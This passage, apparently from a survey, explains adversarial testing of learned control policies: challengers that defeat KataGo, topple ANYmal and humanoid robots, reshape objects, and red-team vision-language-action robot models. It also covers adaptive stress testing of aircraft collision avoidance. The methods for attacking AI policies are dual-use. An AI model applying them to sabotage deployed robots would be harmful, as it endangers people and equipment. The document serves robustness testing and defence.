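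The amount of testing explains part of the contrast with the earlier tests. Ten hours is only 120 episodes, and by the 3/*e* rule a clean run of that length shows only that collisions happen in fewer than about 2.5% of such episodes. The challengers drove for more than 8,000 hours and, depending on the speed range, needed between 245 and 1,031 episodes on average to cause their first collision with the imitation driver. Kuutti and colleagues did not run the hand-designed manoeuvres for as long. Still, luck can't explain why the imitation driver had no collisions in 120 ordinary episodes but crashed in 19% of episodes with a challenger.

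The search could also have missed failures. Each challenger tended to settle on one way of causing crashes, so a tester needs several challengers to see the range of faults. The first collision against the reinforcement-learning driver at speeds from 17 to 35 metres per second came, on average, at episode 2,451 of 2,500, so a slightly shorter search would have found few collisions or none.

### Bystanders and teammates

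A challenger can be a bystander instead of an open opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that take no part in the target's task, keeping every other agent's policy fixed. The bystanders can't see the target's reward or the full state of the simulation, so a separate network uses their partial view to estimate the damage and delay to the target, and the bystanders learn from that estimate. In simulated driving, they cut the targets' success rate by 80% on a highway and by 40% at an intersection.

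Delay is a weaker sign of a fault than a rear-end collision, because a car that gets in the way can hold up any driver. The problem is worse within a team, where a teammate can ruin a shared task by refusing to do its part. We then can't learn anything about the target from its low score. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this in a coin-collecting game, where ordinary challengers cut every target's reward to zero by collecting no coins.

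To exclude pure sabotage, the paper requires the challenger's behaviour to be the best choice with some possible partner. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, a policy that scored 240 when it played with itself scored 4.6 with the restricted challenger. The policy could apparently cooperate only with a partner that shared its habits.

### Were the targets too weak?

None of these targets was an exceptionally strong player. A simulated humanoid that barely keeps its balance might fall for many reasons, and Wang and colleagues point out that a challenger in the MuJoCo games can often win by changing the target's actions only slightly. They chose KataGo to test whether the attack would work on a much stronger policy.

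KataGo chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and judge positions. It plays better the more positions it examines. The challenger learned by the same kind of search, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. A challenger with random weights would lose nearly every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues started it against an early version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold.

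The first challenger tricked KataGo into passing too early, much as Timbers and colleagues' challenger did with AlphaZero. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the challenger lost all 1,000 games against this version.

Researchers trained a second challenger against the amended version of KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

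| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games played | Won by the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These games were against KataGo without the ban on early passing, so the ban didn't create the weakness. At 4,096 positions, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at that setting, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even at 58% the challenger wins more often than it loses.

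The trained challenger transferred poorly to two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the method by studying the challenger's games, then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way. Understanding a failure can therefore be more useful to a tester than the challenger that found it, because a person can try the same idea on other systems.

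Go is a good test because the computer uses the same rules as the real game, so an inaccurate simulator cannot explain KataGo's defeats. The experiment shows that a serious weakness can remain undiscovered despite great strength, deep search and several years of public use, so such failures are not limited to weak policies.

The Go result can't show how often a robot would fail, or how badly. A Go position doesn't change while the player thinks, but a robot works from imperfect sensors and can't spend an hour searching for a better command. A Go player always tries to win, whereas few drivers try to make the car behind them crash. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

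### Newer robots

*RoboStriker* (2026) uses a form of self-play to train humanoid boxers. Humanoids fall so easily that this training often breaks down when they control their motors freely, so the boxers choose from a learned repertoire of movements instead. This stabilises training, but it probably also means that a boxer never meets an opponent collapsed on the ground, the tactic that defeated the runner in You Shall Not Pass.

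In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), simulated robots that play tag learned to lunge, dodge and dive. They also learned some unusual motions that, according to the paper, may exploit the way the simulator computes contact. A challenger that wins by tripping its target may also exploit these contact calculations, which matter less when the target fails just from seeing the challenger.

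Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) moved from simulation to a real field in *Turning Safety into Competence*. In their game, two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2-metre pitch and race to reach each other's line. A robot that falls, leaves the pitch or causes a collision loses at once. Their method trains the policy together with a safety filter, which overrides commands likely to lead to such a failure. They compared it with eight alternatives by finding each policy's most successful opponent in a common pool. That opponent's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 0.11 against the new method and by 0.54 to 0.75 against the alternatives.

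Wu, Yang and colleagues call this margin empirical exploitability. No opponent in the pool had trained against the particular frozen policy it faced, so the margins are lower bounds, and where the margin was 0.11, the true exploitability could be much higher. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did train challengers against the frozen policies they faced, in the video game Street Fighter, and concludes that existing competitive training methods struggle to produce policies that are hard to exploit.

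On the real pitch, a person played the opponent for ten trials in each role. When the robot attacked, policies from four older methods broke a safety rule in 40% to 100% of trials, and the new method's policy did so in 20%. One robot ran off the pitch while turning, and another collided with the person. When the robot defended, one fell while chasing the person. These failures happened on real robots, so they can't be artefacts of a simulator. But Wu, Yang and colleagues report no hardware trials without an opponent, or with one that stood still, so it isn't clear how many of the failures the person's manoeuvres caused.

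## Challengers that control disturbances, sensors, commands or objects

A robot walking alone has no opponent, but a challenger can still test it by controlling part of its surroundings. At each step, the challenger outputs a few numbers, which the simulator might apply as a push, add to a sensor reading or use in place of the operator's command. These numbers are the challenger's action *c*, so the search is still the one-player problem that results from freezing the target policy.

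A simulated blocker is limited by its own body, but a challenger that sets forces directly has no limits unless the testers impose them. They must decide what it may change, by how much and how fast, and these choices define its attack space. The robot will fail under any policy if this space is too wide, and the search will miss failures that could happen in service if it is too narrow.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked through these choices in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* by attacking two walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kg. The simple policy is a small network that walks without seeing the ground. The competition policy also uses a scan of the terrain and rarely fails in the real world. It had helped team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US government contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

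### Limits taken from field experience

Shi and colleagues chose three sources of failure that robots meet in the field: hazardous commands, sensor errors and outside forces. Against the competition policy, the challenger had these limits:

| What the challenger changes | Limit in either direction |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning speed | 0.5 rad/s (about 29° per second) |
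| Error in the robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw | 3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N |

A force of 15 N is about 3% of the robot's weight. The challenger could also change each value by at most a tenth of its maximum in each 0.02-second time step, so it needed at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to the limit. Shi and colleagues give 10,000 N as an example of a force that the limits should exclude.

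The 3° limit comes from comparing the robot's estimate of its own orientation with motion-capture recordings as it crossed a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°, and errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground. The challenger could not alter the joint sensors, because modern ones are very accurate. It also did not alter the terrain scan, whose 208 numbers may be another weak point. Shi and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the best way to search so many dimensions.

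Limits of this kind control the size and speed of each disturbance, but a long sequence of permitted disturbances can still be very unlikely.

### Why the challenger should not just negate the robot's reward

Giving a challenger the negative of the target's reward works when that reward is simply a win or a loss. A walking robot's training reward instead adds up many terms, for following the commanded speed, lifting its feet properly and sparing its motors. When Shi and colleagues gave a challenger the negative of such a reward, the challenger failed to make the robot fall.

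The robot's reward drops to zero when it falls, but walking badly can earn it a negative reward at every step. Suppose a stumbling robot loses 0.5 points per step and the episode has 400 steps left. A challenger that receives the negative of this reward gains 200 points by keeping the robot stumbling until the end, but nothing more if it knocks the robot over. It therefore learns to make the robot walk badly and strain its motors without falling.

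Shi and colleagues wrote a separate reward for the challenger. At each step, it receives

−1 + *c*₁ × *g* + *c*₂ × (ω*x*² + ω*y*²) + *c*₃ × Σ max(0, |τ| / τ_lim − 1)

The −1 penalty applies until the robot fails, so the challenger loses less the sooner it causes a failure. The next term rewards tilt, since *g* is −1 when the robot stands level and rises towards 1 as it tips over. The ω terms reward shaking, measured by how fast the body rolls and pitches. The sum over all joints rewards any torque τ above a joint's limit. The weights *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ set how much each term counts. The tilt, shaking and torque terms give the challenger a signal to learn from before it has caused any falls.

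The researchers then removed parts of this reward to see which ones mattered.

| Challenger's reward | Training iterations until it settled | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 240 | Yes |
| Without tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Without torque | 720 | Yes |
| Without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| Negative of the robot's reward | 320 | No |

The extra reward terms make training two to three times faster, but the challenger can succeed without some of them. It does need the −1 penalty per step, probably because without that penalty it can keep collecting reward by making the robot shake without falling.

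The same problem arises in interpreting other experiments. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported how far their challenger cut a simulated robot's average reward. We can't infer from that drop alone how often the robot fell, because slow or clumsy walking also lowers the reward.

Changing the weights can also reveal different failures. Each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack. With some weight on tilt, shaking and torque, the challenger made the robot fall over. With all three weights at zero, it made the robot's body hit one of its own front legs. With a large weight on torque alone, it overloaded a knee motor as the robot landed on one foot. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

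### Keeping the disturbances smooth

A challenger trained by reinforcement learning tends to switch between the extremes of its allowed range, a pattern that engineers call bang-bang control. Real orientation errors don't usually behave this way, and those in the motion-capture recordings did not change sign often. A fall that depends on an error jumping between +3° and −3° would therefore be weak evidence that the real robot would fall.

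To discourage such jumps, Shi and colleagues added a penalty on the weights of the challenger's own network:

λ × ‖θ₁‖ × ‖θ₂‖ × … × ‖θ*n*‖

Here θ₁ to θ*n* are the weights of the network's layers, and the norm ‖θ*i*‖ is the most by which layer *i* can magnify a change in its input. If three layers have norms of 4, 2 and 3, a change of 0.01 in the input can change the output by at most 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The most by which the whole network can magnify a change is its Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of the norms. Reducing the product makes the challenger respond to similar states with similar disturbances. Because the robot's state mostly changes gradually, the disturbances do too.

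The coefficient λ sets how heavily the smoothness penalty counts against the challenger. The penalty supplements the cap on how fast each value may change, which alone would still let the challenger swing a value from one extreme to the other every 0.4 seconds.

### What random pushes and human testers missed

Shi and colleagues compared the challenger with ordinary push tests on the simple policy. The simulated robot walked forwards on flat ground at 0.4 m/s, and the challenger pushed its body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis, with sideways pushes in one direction only. The four standard tests used the same range of forces:

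- a constant push of random size and direction;
- a random push that changed every two seconds;
- a push of maximum size that changed direction at random every two seconds;
- a single random shove lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the challenger made the robot fall every time. By the 3/*e* rule, 1,000 trials without a fall are good evidence that a random test makes the robot fall less than about 0.3% of the time. They are no evidence of how often it falls when the pushes respond to its movements. The challenger observes the joints and the body's motion at every step, so it can push when the robot is least able to recover.

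Some of the difference could arise because the challenger could change its push at every control step and the standard tests could not. That is unlikely to explain all of it. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random pushes of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. This policy withstood larger forces than one trained without pushes, but a challenger limited to 100 N still made it fall.

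Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics managed to topple a simulated robot running the simple policy when given five minutes each. They used joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 N and to change its sideways and turning commands. In the three volunteers' successful attacks, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds for a challenger. To make the comparison fairer, this challenger could not observe the joints and could change its output only five times a second. It had still practised on far more episodes than anyone could fit into five minutes, so the result is better evidence of the limits of brief manual testing than of human skill.

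The competition policy was harder to defeat. Challengers that controlled only the commands, only the orientation errors or only the foot forces failed to make it fall, but those that controlled any two of these, or all three, succeeded. A challenger with more controls can in principle always do at least as well, because it can leave some unused, but the larger space is harder to search, so success was not certain. The failed attacks don't prove that commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone can't make the robot fall.

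*SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall with less damage, uses hardware experiments to identify six main causes of falls, which rarely occur alone. For example, a sensor may drift while something pushes the robot, or a foot may slip during a control delay. Testing one disturbance at a time will miss these combinations.

A challenger can also use the surroundings in its attack. On simulated stairs, a challenger with access to the terrain scan turned the robot and steered it towards the edge of a step, then used the step to make it fall. On flat ground, it attacked without turning the robot first. Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot whose controller plans its movements from a mathematical model of the body instead of using a trained network. The method therefore isn't specific to neural networks.

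Testers who are unsure where to set a limit can look for the point at which the robot begins to fail. Shi and colleagues trained challengers under many different force limits, with the limit as an input, then lowered it until the robot stayed up. This gives a threshold force for each type of terrain, which is easier to compare between policies than a single pass or fail. The threshold is only an upper bound on the force needed to topple the robot, because a more skilled challenger might do it with less.

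### The test on the real robot

Shi and colleagues repeated one attack on a real ANYmal running the competition policy on flat ground. The challenger controlled the commands and the orientation errors. When the errors could reach 3°, the attack destabilised the robot in both simulation and reality. They stopped the real robot just before it hit the ground to avoid damaging it. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, the robot stayed up in both settings.

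Orientation errors and commands suit this kind of test because they are only numbers in software. Adding 3° to the robot's estimate is the same disturbance on the real machine as in the simulator, so only the robot's response can differ. The agreement at both 2° and 3° suggests the simulator predicted this response quite well.

The test at 2° used a weaker version of the same attack. A challenger trained from the start with a 2° limit might have found a different way to topple the robot. The researchers also left out pushes because they could not reproduce them accurately on the real robot, so the test doesn't check the falls that depended on foot forces. Those forces involve contact with the ground and may be harder to simulate. The test also doesn't estimate how often such a fall would happen in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues later retrained the policy on these attacks.

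### Humanoids and the number of attacks

Testers can also limit how often the challenger acts. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. At each step, the challenger chooses a disturbance and decides whether to use it. Each use deducts a fixed number of points from the challenger's score, so it learns to save its attacks for the moments when they do the most harm.

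The challenger can alter the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its motor commands and how strongly its motors respond. It is rewarded for the robot's falls, tilt, rotation and vertical speed, with the same smoothness penalty that Shi and colleagues use. Unlike theirs, its training also favours disturbances that lower the robot's expected reward.

Policies trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random disturbances, but never against a challenger with the same limits. In one example, the challenger left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked only as it began to climb a flight of stairs. An engineer can see from the timing which part of the movement needs work, which a constant attack would hide. The penalty for each attack must be set carefully, because a challenger that is penalized too heavily hardly attacks at all.

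In other recent attacks on the G1, the meaning of a failure depends on what the attacker could change. Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, had AI coding agents write programs that interfered with the messages between a simulated robot's sensors, commands and walking policy. Without a defence, the robot failed to complete a 3-metre walk in 30 of 40 runs. The programs simulate an intruder, so they test the robot's security rather than its resistance to ordinary noise. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, searched only among legitimate task requests and still caused collisions in simulation and on a real G1.

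### Changing the room or the object

A challenger can also make its only move before the episode starts, by changing the layout of a room or the shape of an object. It then has no sequence of disturbances to learn, so testers usually search with a general-purpose optimiser.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues optimised the layout of maze walls to find mazes in which trained agents failed to reach the goal. The agents navigated from a first-person view, and such agents had reached human-level performance on average in randomly generated mazes. Some of the mazes they failed in were surprisingly simple, which makes the failures more convincing because a competent agent could clearly have solved them. Other agents also failed in the same mazes, including some with very different networks. This suggests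 that the failures were partly due to something the agents shared, such as the kind of mazes they had trained on.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that cause robot arms to fail. Each object's surface is a mesh of small triangles. A person or an AI model picks some points on the mesh for the search to move, called handles, and others that stay in place, called anchors. The software bends the rest of the surface smoothly to fit. In each of ten rounds, the search tries ten shapes, running the frozen policy on each one many times in simulation. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and varies them to make the next round's shapes.

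Anchors help keep the task possible. No policy could insert a USB plug with a bent metal end, so the researchers anchored that end and let the search change the rest. In some experiments, they also limited the average distance the handles could move. The table gives the largest drop in success rate as a percentage of the policy's normal rate, so a 50% drop means the policy succeeded half as often as usual.

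| Task | Drop without a distance limit | Drop with a distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a USB plug using position data | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a USB plug using a 3D scan | 72% | 43% |

These figures may exaggerate the weakness a little, because each is the worst result from about 100 shapes. Trials with real objects don't have this problem. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed two of the altered plugs and tested each 40 times with a real robot arm. The policy inserted the normal plug in 90% of trials but the altered ones in 22.5% and 55%, compared with 25% and 45% in simulation. For grasping, they printed an altered mustard bottle and an altered screwdriver and tested each 20 times. Success fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver.

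After the researchers retrained the policy separately on each altered plug shape, it succeeded in 90% and 82.5% of real trials. The altered plugs could therefore be inserted, and the original failures came from the policy.

The search mattered less for grasping than for ANYmal. Random changes to the same kind of handles reduced success by 65%, compared with 76% for the full search. A grasping policy that loses most of its success on the worst of some randomly altered shapes doesn't have a rare weakness, and ordinary random testing would soon reveal it if the testers thought to vary the shape.

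### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Even after training on large collections of robot demonstrations, they can fail when a scene changes slightly.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for difficult scenes in simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each scene has 25 adjustable numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, as well as the colours and reflections. If a change contradicts the instruction, the software repairs it. For example, if the instruction mentions a bowl next to a plate and the search has moved them apart, it moves them back together with the smallest possible adjustment.

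Their method, a quality-diversity search, looks for many different failures instead of only the worst one. It groups scenes by the activity they produce inside the model and looks for a high failure rate in each group. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) applies the same kind of search to the ground under a legged robot.

Zhao and colleagues ran each scene four times and rejected it if the model failed every time. A scene that the model completes at least once must be possible, so this rule removes impossible tasks without a second policy. It also removes possible tasks that the model always fails, which may expose its most serious weaknesses.

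The researchers also sampled scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, which shows what happens when the limits are too wide. The last column below gives the number of scenes, out of 800, in which the model failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

| Model | Success in normal scenes | Success in scenes from the search | Usable scenes from even sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 54.8% | 0 |
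| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 47.2% | 29 |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 38.0% | 179 |

Most of the evenly sampled scenes were so unusual that the models always failed, so those failures could not distinguish a weak model from an impossible task. The search found hundreds of usable scenes for each model by starting near normal scenes and moving outwards.

Four runs are too few to tell whether a single scene is difficult. A model that succeeds 96.8% of the time has a 12% chance of failing at least once in four runs, so a normal scene could be mistaken for a difficult one. The success rates in the table are more reliable because they come from new runs across many scenes.

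A robot can also finish its task but do something dangerous on the way. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added one hazardous or fragile object to a simulated scene, left the instruction unchanged and counted unsafe actions, such as picking up the wrong object or knocking something over. The search moves the object towards the gripper's path until the unsafe action happens, for up to ten rounds. It succeeded in 64.9% of cases for the weakest of six models and 95.5% for π0.5. The more capable models took more unsafe actions, perhaps because they more reliably reached the part of the task where the object lay.

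The rate for a fixed scene is lower because the search stops at the first unsafe action, which may have happened by chance. When the researchers reran the finished scenes, π0.5 acted unsafely in 59.3% of single trials, and at least once in five trials for 87.7% of scenes.

π0 and π0.5 were also tested on real robot arms, with a knife on top of the target object and cups along the arm's path. The arms picked up the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. Without these additions, they had completed the tasks more than 90% of the time. The cups are a clear test because the arm could have gone around them. The knife result is harder to judge, since a safe robot would have had to move the knife first or refuse the task, and the instruction mentioned neither.

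## Which failures are worth finding

A challenger with enough freedom can nearly always make a policy fail, but many of the failures it finds are of no use to an engineer. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. The tested car couldn't avoid the collision, and very few drivers would ever cause it. If the challenger is rewarded for any collision, its reward doesn't favor more useful failures, so once it finds this one, it may repeat it in every later episode.

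Testers prefer failures that are likely to happen in service, that a better policy would have avoided, and that differ from those already found. Researchers have built each of these preferences into the search. The preferences require, respectively, a probability for every disturbance, a standard of competent behaviour, and a measure of how much two failures differ, none of which the simulator supplies.

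### A reward for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing trains a challenger to find the most likely failure. It needs a disturbance model, *p*(*x* | *s*), which gives the probability of each disturbance *x* when the simulation is in state *s*. Testers can fit this model to data or base it on expert judgement. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. The most likely failure is the sequence with the largest product among those that end in a failure event.

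Reinforcement learning adds rewards up and doesn't multiply them, so the challenger receives the logarithm of each probability. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the sequence with the highest sum also has the highest probability. The full reward has three parts:

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step before the end;
- a bonus *B* if the episode ends in a failure event;
- −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* is the miss distance, a measure of how close the episode came to failure.

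For two aircraft, *d* is the smallest distance between them during the flight. Without this term, a challenger that has never caused a failure would get no more reward for a near miss than for an uneventful flight.

If *L* is the sum of the logarithms, a sequence that ends in failure earns *L* + *B* in total and a safe one earns *L* − *d*. Every failure gets the same bonus, so the likeliest failure earns more than any other failure, however violent. But the challenger also compares failures with safe episodes, which are usually far more probable. The likeliest failure has the highest total of all only if

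*B* > (*L*safe − *d*) − *L*fail

where *L*safe − *d* is the highest total that any safe sequence can earn. Lee and colleagues put this condition in words: the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty must be "sufficiently large". Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, get the same effect with no bonus and a heavy penalty for episodes that end without a failure. In one of their examples, a cart balancing a pole, the penalty is 10,000 points.

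A small example shows why the size of the bonus matters. Suppose four sideways gusts hit a hovering drone. The gusts are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The drone hits a wall if the gusts add up to 6 or more, or if any single gust reaches 4. The log-probability of a gust *x* is −*x*²/2 plus a constant, which we can ignore because it is the same for every sequence of four gusts.

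| Gusts | Log-probability *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Safe, 6 short of the limit |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2 | Safe, 2 short of the limit |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −4.5 | Hits the wall |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | −8 | Hits the wall |

The four moderate gusts are about 33 (e^3.5) times as likely as the single large one. They are the most likely failure because any other way of reaching a total of 6 has a larger sum of squares.

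Now let the miss distance be the amount by which the total falls short of 6. With no bonus, four gusts of 1 score −2 − 2 = −4, which beats the −4.5 of the most likely failure, so the challenger does best by pushing the drone close to the wall without hitting it. No safe sequence scores more than −4, so any bonus above 0.5 makes the most likely failure score higher. In a real simulator, testers don't know these scores in advance, so they choose a very large bonus.

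A large enough bonus makes the most likely failure the best answer, but the search may not find it. Lee and colleagues used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which is guaranteed to find the best sequence only as the number of episodes approaches infinity. Koren and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing can get stuck at a local optimum. In practice, testers get the most likely failure that the search found, which may not be the most likely one overall.

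### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large aircraft. Both systems track nearby traffic and advise pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

The agency supplied ACAS X as a finished program that didn't reveal its internal state, so the challenger couldn't jump back to an earlier state. Instead, the challenger chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. A seed is a number that fixes the random values that follow it, so the same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter. The challenger built a tree of seeds. At each branch it favoured seeds that had led to high rewards or that it had rarely tried, and it completed each episode with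 random seeds.

The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft. A statistical model based on US radar data supplied starting positions likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. The challenger controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advice to follow. When ACAS X gave advice, the pilots waited five seconds, or three if the advice had changed, and then followed it perfectly.

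Within 2,000 episodes per encounter, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Most of these collisions had several causes. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots responded, so a pilot advised to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, fast turns or descents left too little time. Some pilots first did the opposite of what ACAS X advised and then complied, and some suddenly accelerated towards the other aircraft just as the two were about to pass. The pilots' response delay contributed to all four patterns.

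The 18% is the share of hazardous starting positions from which a directed search found at least one near-collision, not a failure rate. A later prototype had a near-collision in about 0.017% of almost six million encounters simulated at random from the same statistical model. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe. The search did do much better than chance, because random sampling with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

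The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters in which three aircraft headed for the same point. Some came from a clear design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they followed the same vertical speed and stayed at similar heights. The developers of ACAS X and TCAS already knew of this problem and were working on it. In another encounter, an aircraft was caught between one below it and one descending from above. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether any advice would have saved it. The challenger's reward doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from one caused by a design fault.

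### Failures in one system but not in another

A new version of a system can be safer overall but worse in some situations. To find these situations, Lee and colleagues extended the method to differential adaptive stress testing, which runs two copies of the simulator on the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The challenger gains the bonus if the tested system fails and loses it if the baseline fails. Its reward is also higher when the aircraft pass close to each other in the first simulation and far apart in the second. The log-probabilities from both simulations count as before.

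| System under test | Baseline | Starting positions searched | Near-collisions found | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 2,700 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 2,700 | 39 | 22 |

The search kept the ten best sequences from each starting position, so several of the near-collisions may be variations of one another. So the last column is the better comparison. It agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS.

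In one of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft were closing on each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could. It then gave stronger advice in the same direction, which now brought them back together. With TCAS, which gave no advice, the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues link this failure to ACAS X alerting later than TCAS, which helps it give about half as many alerts. An engineer who sees this failure may reasonably decide to leave the system as it is.

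A differential failure suggests that the tested system could have done better, since the baseline escaped from the same position, but that escape may be partly luck. The same seeds produce the same manoeuvres only until the two systems give different advice. After that, the pilots in the two simulations may fly differently, and the challenger picks seeds that turn out badly for the tested system and well for the baseline. Replaying the exact manoeuvres from the failed encounter against the baseline would be a stricter test.

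### The most likely failure and the total risk

A policy can fail in many ways, and its failure rate is the sum of all their probabilities. Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures" because every other failure is at most as likely, but this bound applies only to each single sequence. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion and a million other failures are each half as likely, the total is about one in 2,000.

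We could bound the total probability of failure by multiplying the highest probability of any failure sequence by the number of sequences that end in failure. But nobody knows that number, and it can be enormous. With seven possible disturbances at each of 20 steps, there are about 80 million billion sequences in all. The argument also assumes that the search has found the true optimum. If it has stopped at a local optimum, some other failure is more probable than the one it found, and the bound fails even for single sequences.

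Testers can also misjudge how common different kinds of failure are if they compare only the most likely sequence of each kind. In the drone example, four gusts of 1.5 are 33 times as likely as one gust of 4. But the chance that the gusts add up to at least 6 is 0.135%, and the chance that at least one reaches 4 is 0.013%, so the first kind of failure is only about 11 times as common as the second. The two ratios differ because each kind includes many sequences besides its most likely one.

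When disturbances vary continuously, *p* is a probability density, and any exact sequence has a probability of zero. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision, which they treat only as a relative measure. Such densities can rank sequences of the same length, but the ranking of sequences of different lengths can depend on the units. Switching from feet to metres multiplies the density by a conversion factor at each step, so it changes the densities of longer sequences more.

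Which failure is most likely also depends on the disturbance model. Suppose the gusts follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The log-probability of a gust is then −√2 × |*x*| plus a constant, and the single gust of 4 becomes about 17 times likelier than the four gusts of 1.5. The search would therefore return a different failure, even though the drone and the wall are the same.

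Testers often lack the data to choose between such models. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no suitable driving data for *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), so they set the probabilities by hand. For example, they gave moderate braking a probability of 1 in 100 per time step and hard braking 1 in 1,000. The simulator in the ACAS X study left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore expect sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft to be even rarer than their model predicts.

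The survey by Corso, Moss and colleagues treats finding the most likely failure as a separate task from estimating the total probability of failure, and that estimate usually calls for importance sampling. The most likely failure is still a sensible place to start repairs if the policy could have avoided it.

### Failures that the policy could have avoided

A likely failure can still be unavoidable. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The challenger controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. With the ordinary reward, it mostly found collisions that were not the car's fault. In one, the car slowed and the pedestrian walked into its side.

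Their remedy, reward augmentation, adds knowledge about driving to the challenger's reward. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules under which no collisions would happen if everyone followed them. The rules define a safe distance. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, it is

*v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*

where ρ is the response time, *a* is the most the car may accelerate during that time, and *b* is the braking it must then apply. If the obstacle is closer than this, and the car is also too close to it sideways, the car must brake at the required rate once its response time has passed. Any step at which it doesn't counts as improper. The changed reward accepts a collision as a failure only if the share of improper steps is above a threshold.

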